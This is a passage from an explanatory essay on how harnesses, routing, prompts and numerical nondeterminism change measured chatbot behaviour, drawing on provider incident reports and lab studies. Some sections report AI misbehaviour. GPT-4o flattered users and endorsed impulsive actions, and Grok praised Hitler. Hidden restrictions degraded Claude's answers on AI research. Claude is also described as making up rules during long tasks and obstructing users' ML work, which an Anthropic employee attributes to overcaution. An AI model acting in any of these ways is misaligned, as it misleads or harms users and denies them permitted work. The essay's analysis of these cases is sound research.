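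The pattern for Astra fits this explanation. Where both harnesses solved a game, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The bottom row is puzzling, though, because the score still rose by 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may have contributed more to the gain than OpenAI's account suggests, or the preserved state may contain something besides private reasoning. ARC Prize switched both features together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

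People disagreed about which score describes Astra. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, because each gets the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI argued in July that discarding a model's reasoning tests it under conditions it wasn't trained for and doesn't meet in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI recommended that evaluators use the settings in its products.

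The worst confusion came from comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's own coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. That is still a huge improvement, but the original comparison also credited the new model with the effect of the new harness.

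TNW concludes that the higher score came from an assembled product, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This seems a little unfair, since TNW also notes that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any API customer can call. The Standard harness is an assembled system too, and its discarding of the reasoning is a design decision that doesn't bring the test closer to measuring the bare weights. Scores from one shared harness are more useful for choosing between Astra and Claude, while the 99.9 per cent is more informative for a developer who plans to use OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

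Other companies' models also gain from different harnesses. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Astra's lead over Claude could therefore look very different if each model ran with the best software available for it.

### Personality drift and the replay control

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned or usual character. Some drift comes from the model itself. Li and colleagues (2024) had the open model LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds (summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026). One proposed cause, reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is attention decay, in which the system prompt makes up less of the input and has less influence on the reply as the conversation grows.

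*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for drift in three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, by tracking their internal activity along a direction that separates the usual assistant character from others. The models drifted away from the assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy or therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

*ContextEcho* (2026) nevertheless found drift in much longer coding sessions. It took snapshots at 12 points in a recorded 1,242-turn Claude Code session and asked 23 models the same 25 questions. On a scale from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), the average gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points. Drift was common but depended heavily on the model.

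Because the weights can cause drift, a researcher who sees a chatbot's character change in an app has at least two explanations to choose from. She can compare them with a replay control:

1. Save the transcript from the app.
2. Send the first 39 turns and the next user message through the API to the closest matching model, with nothing dropped or summarised and no reminder.
3. Collect several replies and score them in the same way as the app's reply.
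4. Do the same for the first turn, to measure how far the app and the API differed before the conversation got long.

The fourth step is necessary because the app's system prompt may make it warmer or colder from the start. Suppose the replies get these invented scores for warmth, out of 10:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| API replay | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The change that the replay doesn't reproduce is:

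(5 − 8) − (6 − 7) = −2

So the transcript alone was enough to produce one point of the cooling, and the other two points need another explanation, such as a reminder, a lost turn or a switch to a different model. This assumes that the original gap between the app and the API would otherwise have stayed the same. The app reply at turn 40 is also only one sample, so she needs many conversations before a two-point difference means much.

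The replay can also show the opposite pattern, in which the API replies turn cold while the app's replies stay warm. The app's software may then be keeping the character stable. The long-conversation reminder might have this effect, because Anthropic uses it to help Claude keep to its instructions, which include using a warm tone. In that case, a study of the app alone would miss the weights' tendency to produce colder replies.

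Replaying one transcript also avoids a problem in the Princeton conversations, where the simulated user's later messages differed between the app and the API. But the saved transcript contains replies that the app influenced. If a reminder made Claude colder from turn 25 onwards, turns 25 to 39 contain cold replies, and the model may continue in that style through the API without any reminder. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the conversation alone had caused the change. She can check by replaying the transcript only up to turn 24 and letting the API model write its own replies to the user's later messages, although some of those messages may no longer fit the new replies.

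The visible transcript also lacks any hidden reasoning that the app retained, and the results with Astra suggest that this could matter. If a model reasons before it answers, replaying the full visible transcript may give it less information than the app did.

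## Incidents in which the system around the model failed or changed

Researchers outside a company can't change its router or sampling code to see what happens. Sometimes the company makes such a change by accident, users notice that the chatbot is behaving differently, and the company publishes an explanation. Such an incident is a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't make but can learn from as if they had, but usually only the company can check which layer was at fault.

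| Incident | Dates | What changed, according to the developer | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | 24–29 April 2025 | The model, through further training | Yes |
| Grok keeps bringing up South Africa | 14 May 2025 | System prompt | No |
| Grok praises Hitler | 7–8 July 2025 | Code that supplied old instructions | No |
| Claude's replies get worse | 5 August–18 September 2025 | Routing, computation and selection of tokens | Unclear for the routing fault, otherwise no |
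| Claude Code gets worse | 4 March–20 April 2026 | Reasoning setting, conversation history, system prompt | No |
| Claude Fable 5 holds back on AI research | June 2026 | Hidden restrictions | Not stated |

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed of these explanations. The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a million-token context window. Those servers gave worse replies. On 29 August, a routine change in how requests were spread across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September.

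A fault of this size is hard to see in an average. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 80 per cent of a test right and the wrong servers got 50 per cent (both figures are invented). Misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the average by 0.24 percentage points, and misrouting 16 per cent would lower it by 4.8. The routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A researcher running long conversations could have found some poor throughout and others normal, and she might have attributed the difference to her prompts.

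On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the worst figure above, so someone comparing Anthropic's API with Bedrock on 31 August might also have wrongly concluded that Amazon was serving a better model.

Anthropic blames infrastructure but doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse replies. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that those servers ran a model with different training. If he was right, the misrouted users got different weights, and the incident belongs with the router cases rather than the faults in computation.

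The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in the middle of an English answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. A study of multilingual behaviour in that week could have reported, with a transcript as evidence, that Claude spontaneously switches languages.

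The third fault was in token selection, and its history went back to December 2024. Anthropic's models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the software that translates code into chip instructions) carried out some operations at 32 bits. At 16 bits, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, while at 32 bits the first is larger. Two steps that should have picked the same token as most probable could therefore pick different ones, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out. Anthropic had found this at temperature zero and added a workaround.

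In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

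In the customer service example from the first section, suppose the sampler, at a temperature of 1, drops "look up the order" and divides its probability among the remaining options in proportion to their existing probabilities. The chance of denial rises from 0.019 to 0.053 and the correct action becomes impossible, even though the model's scores haven't changed. The bug depended on batch size and even on which operations ran before or after it, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

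Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic's explanation changed over nine days. In a notice of 9 September, quoted by Willison (2025), the company stated that a bug had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, it added Opus 3 to the affected models in an update to *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), a log on its status page. By its final report on 17 September, it had confirmed the token-selection bug only for Haiku 3.5 and had been unable to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. A researcher who used the first notice to decide which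 results to discard would have kept faulty Opus 3 data and perhaps thrown out good Sonnet 4 data.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, all outside the weights:

| Change | Dates | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster but less intelligent replies |
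| Earlier reasoning deleted after a break | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Only the second was a programming error. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, Anthropic meant to delete older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

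Suppose a programmer asks a model to tidy a file, and the model reasons that one odd-looking function must stay because another program calls it. When the programmer returns from an hour's lunch, the history still contains the edits but not the reason for keeping the function, so the model may well delete it. A researcher reading such sessions would probably report that Claude forgets its plans in long tasks. An automated benchmark would have missed the problem, since test programs seldom pause for an hour mid-task.

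The prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic had tested these limits for several weeks without finding a problem. It discovered the 3 per cent drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. Because it had introduced the limits on the day it released Opus 4.7, anyone who tried the new model in Claude Code that weekend was also trying the new prompt.

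Claude Code's default settings still differed between models after the faults were fixed. By 23 April, it ran Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" effort and every other model at "high". Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 at their defaults would therefore have mixed a difference in weights with a difference in effort.

According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected. Claude Code sends requests to that API, and the changes were to those requests. A researcher who wrote her own API requests would have seen no decline and might have concluded that users were imagining it. A researcher who used Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, would have been affected, even though she also accessed the model through code.

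There is some outside evidence for this decline. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away, with less reasoning. InfoQ (2026) judged that her findings fit Anthropic's account closely, although Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of them. Her logs are good evidence that behaviour changed, but nobody could have determined from session files alone whether the cause was a lower effort setting or a new model. Some users weren't satisfied by Anthropic's explanation, and Fortune (2026) quoted complaints that the company had "gaslit" them for weeks before admitting to a problem.

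### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X answered a question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, one of many such replies that day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and that many were deleted. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had changed the account's prompt without authorisation, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI never gave the wording of the change or named the person who made it.

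A similar case in February was easier to check because outsiders had seen the prompt text themselves, while in May they had only xAI's description. Fortune (2025) reported that users reading Grok's system prompt had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a new employee and removed the instruction.

Researchers studying Grok's politics on 14 May would have found that its answers kept returning to South Africa. Because this started and stopped suddenly, they might have suspected that something had been changed, but they couldn't have told from the timing whether it was the prompt or the model, since a company can replace either overnight.

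In a worse failure in July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers tested removing parts of them and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", one had it reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and one had it reply like a human and be engaging. The second line in particular led Grok to add more hate to threads of hateful posts. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt that part of the system.

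Outsiders had instead blamed the published prompt, which xAI had changed at around the same time. Fortune (2025) quoted the programmer Lucas Hansen, who connected Grok's shift to the right with that change. Willison's best guess was also the published lines, including one about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. The lines that xAI blamed were not in the published history. Someone who had pasted the public prompt into an API call to reproduce the failure would have been testing the wrong instructions, and she could have concluded little from a normal reply.

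xAI claimed more than its experiments could support. It told users that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports, and its head of legal affairs later gave members of Congress much the same answer. The experiments may well show that these lines set off the posts in Grok. They don't show that the weights were irrelevant, because another model might have received the same lines and refused. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought that a small prompt change could not push other models into Nazism. The lawmakers had asked why observers shouldn't blame the training data and weights, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). One could test this by giving the three lines and the same X threads to several companies' models. If only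 Grok produced the posts, the cause would be an interaction between its weights and its instructions.

The incident also affected the next model, Grok 4, through a different layer, web search. When asked for its surname, it found posts about the scandal online and answered "MechaHitler". xAI responded with an added instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. A researcher who hadn't looked at the searches could easily have taken the answer as a sign that the Nazi persona was in the new model's weights.

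### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025 the weights were at fault, and OpenAI changed the system prompt first because that was quicker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates each step, which makes it possible to reconstruct what ChatGPT's users were getting from GPT-4o:

| Date | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Moving from old to new | Apparently unchanged |
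| 26 April to late on 27 April | New | Apparently unchanged |
| Night of 27–28 April | New | Patched to reduce flattery |
| 28–29 April | Moving back to old | Patched |

The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had combined to cause this by weakening the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases.

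OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so a researcher who recorded only "GPT-4o, ChatGPT" would have had no warning that the weights had changed.

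Many outsiders suspected the system prompt, with some reason. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker, extracted versions of the prompt from before and after the patch, and Fortune (2025) reported on the comparison. The older version had ChatGPT "match the user's vibe". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed this phrase wasn't the cause, although it looked like an obvious one, and that other observers had found it was much older than the problem.

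A well-run experiment could have led to the same mistake. A researcher who sent the same prompts on Sunday afternoon and again early on Monday would probably have found less flattery on Monday and correctly attributed the drop to the new system prompt. That result would not have shown that the old prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction can suppress a tendency acquired in training, as the accuracy prompt did in Pulipaka and colleagues' test.

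### Faults and restrictions that users don't see

Companies investigate when enough people complain. Anthropic's routing fault ran at a low level for more than three weeks before a change on 29 August made it much worse, and without that change it might have gone unnoticed for longer. In its report, Anthropic mentions the temperature-zero bug of December 2024 only as background to a later fault, and doesn't say how long the bug had existed or how many replies it had altered. We therefore can't tell from published incidents how common such faults are, though outsiders who repeat the same tests over months may catch some that nobody has announced.

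Companies can also change replies secretly and on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added restrictions that could alter answers about language model research without telling the user. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that the aim was to stop people using Claude to develop rival models, and that Anthropic withdrew the restrictions on 10 June, two days after introducing them. It replaced them with blocks and diversions that users can see. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research in those two days may have published a low score partly caused by the restrictions. In its Claude Code report that April, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its employee Edwin Arbus later conceded that hiding the restrictions from users had been a mistake.

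In November 2026, other users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects, and some offered its own confessions as proof. Arbus denied that Claude had been trained to do this. He blamed part of the behaviour on "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Opus 5.5 and in its own work too. The confessions don't help decide the matter. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* cites Drew Breunig's observation that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right. A researcher could test this better by replaying the session with the self-made rules deleted from the history. If the obstruction stopped, the rules would be the likely cause. If it continued, the researcher would have to look at the weights or at something the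 provider had added.

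## Laboratory measurements of variation at temperature zero

Replies at temperature zero vary even on servers without bugs like Anthropic's token-selection fault. In theory they should be identical, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so many researchers run each question only once. Laboratory tests on open models show how risky this is, and because the experimenters control the hardware, they can also look for the cause of the variation.

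### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, shows with two lines of arithmetic:

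(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer loses the 0.1 when adding it to the huge number in the first line, but keeps it in the second, where the huge numbers cancel first. He also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

Language models usually run in BF16, a coarser format that uses 16 bits per number. The next number above 1 that it can represent is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each step rounds back down. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

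A model's raw scores come from many such sums, so they can differ slightly between two runs. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the top token is well ahead of the others. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where the top two tokens were close. On one hardware set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word on each set-up, and the two replies diverged from there.

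### Why the order changes

The older explanation is that the variation comes from parallel processing. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first on that run. Yuan and colleagues give roughly this explanation, and He quotes their paper as an example of the view he disputes.

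He agrees that rounding depends on the order of addition, but not that the order changes at random. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. According to him, the operations that produce a reply don't normally add numbers in whatever order they arrive. But when he multiplied one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

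The reason is how the software divides up the work:

1. When a batch contains many requests, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish.
2. When it contains few, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and then combines the subtotals.
3. The additions now happen in a different order, and the rounding changes.

Software is *batch-invariant* if it computes the same numbers for a request whatever the size of its batch. Most serving software isn't, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A customer who repeats a request can therefore get a different reply, even though the server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same set of requests would always produce the same replies. Horace He considers variation in batch size the main reason nearly all endpoints vary at temperature zero,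 and expects it to affect servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs too.

The evidence favours his account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text alone twice, then in a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same top token, but the batched run sometimes gave a different one. Yuan and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question because they compared different set-ups instead of repeating the same one. His account leaves out sums that are split across several chips, as they are when providers serve their largest models.

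He also found that the order can depend on how much of a conversation the server has cached. For example, software that processes tokens in blocks of 32 needs four blocks for 128 new tokens. If 80 of those tokens are cached and the software handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest. A researcher who replays a saved transcript in one request may therefore get slightly different scores from those in the original conversation, even if the text is identical.

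### A thousand replies to one question

To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, with each reply running to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different replies. The most common appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match word for word less than 8 per cent of the time.

All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, and a grader would mark them the same. Most of the variety must have come later, because the 992 matching replies went on to split into dozens of versions. The number of distinct texts is therefore a poor measure of how often a scored answer changes.

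When He switched to batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with his first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

### How much test scores change

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. These are the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for length:

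| Model | AIME accuracy, BF16 | AIME accuracy, FP32 | MATH500 accuracy, BF16 | AIME reply length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 119 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length. These are standard deviations, so the extremes were further apart. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17.5 points. Each of AIME's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the same model with the same settings solved at least six more problems on one set-up than on another.

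This is an extreme case, because AIME is a very small test and the top two models in the table write long chains of reasoning, so an early flip can affect thousands of later tokens. On MATH500, a longer maths test, over 90 per cent of the first model's answers diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. Even in BF16, the model's accuracy varied by about one percentage point.

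Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The first model's average AIME score had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute most of this variation to numerical precision. That would be surprising, since 16 random draws on each of 30 problems would vary by a point or two even with perfect arithmetic. With 64 runs, FP32 also varied more than the less precise BF16. But the results show that averaging many runs makes the score much steadier, whatever the source of the variation.

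### Which tokens are at risk

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times per prompt on four kinds of chip, with each prompt run alongside randomly chosen questions. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. Over the 50 runs, about 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 points.

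The large movements were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9). The raw scores wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, flattens out near 0 and 1. With only two candidate tokens, a small change Δz in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability p by about:

Δp ≈ p × (1 − p) × Δz

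If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1.

At temperature zero, a change in a token's probability matters only if it changes which token ranks first. A token at 70 per cent can move by several points and still be far ahead of a runner-up at 20 per cent. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, all 62 flips happened where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart, roughly the gap between probabilities of 41 and 39 per cent. Only 4.3 per cent of the steps were that close. At higher temperatures, every change in probability matters because it alters the token's chance of being selected.

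Rare flips add up over a long reply. If each token has an independent chance f of flipping, the chance that a reply of n tokens contains at least one flip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on school maths problems, about 0.65 per cent of tokens flipped and the average answer had 119 tokens. The formula then predicts that 54 per cent of answers will diverge, and 53.8 per cent did. At the same rate, almost every 1,000-token reply would diverge.

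Short answers can vary too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) changed only the batch size for three open models in BF16. The first token changed for 2.1 per cent of inputs, and by the 20th token a quarter of the replies had diverged. In FP32 nothing changed. The models received raw text without a chat template, so their next-token probabilities may have been more evenly spread than a chatbot's would be. Still, on a questionnaire with one-letter answers, the first token is the whole answer. If a model is almost equally likely to open with "Sorry" or "Sure", the number of other customers using the server could determine whether a researcher records a refusal.

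Researchers cannot recommend any batch size as safe. Three groups each measured a different kind of variation. Yuan and colleagues compared hardware set-ups and found more variation with smaller batches. Fu and colleagues compared runs with different neighbouring prompts and found more variation with larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared solo and batched runs and found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

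Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the problem can disappear by chance at particular text lengths and batch sizes. With texts of 512 tokens, one model's scores were the same at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed more than half of the steps, while a batch of 32 disturbed none. A laboratory that checked its equipment with only one prompt length could easily miss the problem.

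### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Result | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant software | 1,000 identical replies | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Running everything in FP32 | 2.2% of MATH500 answers diverge | About twice the memory and time of BF16 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Storing weights in 16 bits, computing in 32 | Under 3.4% diverge | Slower than BF16, but 34% less memory than full FP32 | Yuan and colleagues |
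| Recomputing only the near-ties | Identical replies | An extra check on 8% to 18.6% of steps | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty |
| Fine-tuning the model to avoid near-ties | 38.1% diverge instead of 53.8% | 2.9 points of accuracy | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty |

The last remedy is Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's own. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two raw scores fell below a margin m:

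penalty = max(0, m − gap)

The paper sets m at twice a measured near-maximum of the numerical disturbance, because the disturbance might lower the leading score and raise the runner-up by that maximum at the same time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths problems, this cut token flips by 35 per cent. The paper's abstract reports an accuracy loss of 1.3 to 2.9 points, but the 35 per cent reduction came with the 2.9-point loss. The setting that lost 1.3 points cut flips by only 10 per cent.

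The remaining flips happened at gaps as large as before, and the benefit didn't carry over to programming tasks. The researchers could train only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, so nobody knows yet whether the method would work on a large one. A more basic objection for someone studying an existing model is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the steadier replies would come from a different model than the one she meant to study.

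### Whether identical replies are the right goal

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a model to repeat itself hides the full distribution of its replies, which is what researchers should study. They report that single deterministic runs underestimate rare dangerous replies and miss failures that appear when someone rewords the prompt. They accept that bit-for-bit repetition is useful for debugging and some audits, but for most purposes they prefer *distributional reproducibility*, in which the frequencies of different replies stay the same across sets of runs.

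A single greedy run can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives harmful advice in 2 per cent of sampled replies, the greedy reply will probably look harmless, and repeating it a thousand times won't reveal the harmful ones. This limitation comes from greedy decoding, which batch-invariant software doesn't require. A researcher can use the software to sample 1,000 replies at a temperature of 1, each with a different recorded seed (the starting value for the random numbers). Another laboratory with the same hardware and software could then reproduce the whole distribution, reply by reply.

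Numerical noise is also a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in 0.8 per cent of replies. If it was nearly tied with "Queens", as the flips suggest, sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced the two about equally often. The 0.8 per cent reflects the mix of batches on He's server that day and is almost no guide to the probability the model gave to those words.

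### Temperature and seeds in current APIs

With several recent commercial models, researchers can no longer ask for greedy decoding at all:

| Model | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic accepts it, but not together with top-p |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Anthropic returns an error for any value but the default; OpenRouter ignores the setting |
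| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | OpenRouter ignores it |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI returns an error |

The first row comes from a migration guide by Anthropic. The error for Opus 4.7 comes from a forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, whose writer cites a later Anthropic guide and asks what to do about programs that relied on temperature zero. For GPT-6 Astra, LiteLLM, a software library for calling many companies' models, warns users to leave the temperature unset, and APIYI, a reseller, got the same error in its tests. Callers can still choose among the five levels of reasoning effort listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and researchers should check the temperature setting again on any new model.

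A researcher who gets an error at least knows that her setting had no effect. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request that includes a temperature still goes through but the setting does nothing, and OpenRouter treats Opus 4.7 the same way. A researcher could therefore report "temperature 0" in her methods section when the model had sampled at its default for the whole study. To check, she can ask for a random number between 1 and 1,000 fifty times. If the answers vary widely, the setting is being ignored. Matching answers are less informative, because models often favour a particular number.

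A seed fixes only the sampler's random draws, so it does not guarantee identical output. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output when it offered a seed in its API. OpenAI also provided a "system fingerprint", a code in the reply that helps callers notice changes on OpenAI's side. Two replies with the same seed but different fingerprints are therefore not a fair test of repeatability.

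### Repeating the runs

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average accuracy, the average response length and error bars. For a single run with greedy decoding, they recommend FP32 precision. Customers of a hosted model normally can't choose its precision, so they have to rely on repeated sampling.

Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a researcher wants to know whether a new system prompt improves accuracy by 3 points. If she runs the test once with each prompt, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points (√2 × 2), so a 3-point gain could easily be noise. With 16 independent runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference between the average scores falls to 0.7 points. She should spread the runs for both prompts over busy and quiet hours, because requests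 sent in a single burst may all run under similar server conditions, or even share a batch.

A researcher should also keep the results for each question. With only one run per question, a study could record "refused" both for a question the model refuses in 11 of 20 runs and for one it refuses in all 20, but only the second result is likely to hold when somebody else tries it.

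## Statistical tests of what a hosted endpoint serves

Batching makes replies vary on one server, but moving an open-weight model from one host to another may produce bigger differences. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 companies in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3.1 through an API in late 2025. The companies' prices were more alike than their context limits, supported features or error messages. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's name doesn't identify what a customer is using, and that a description should include at least the host, version, limits and date. They didn't check whether the hosts ran identical weights.

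### How hosts change a model

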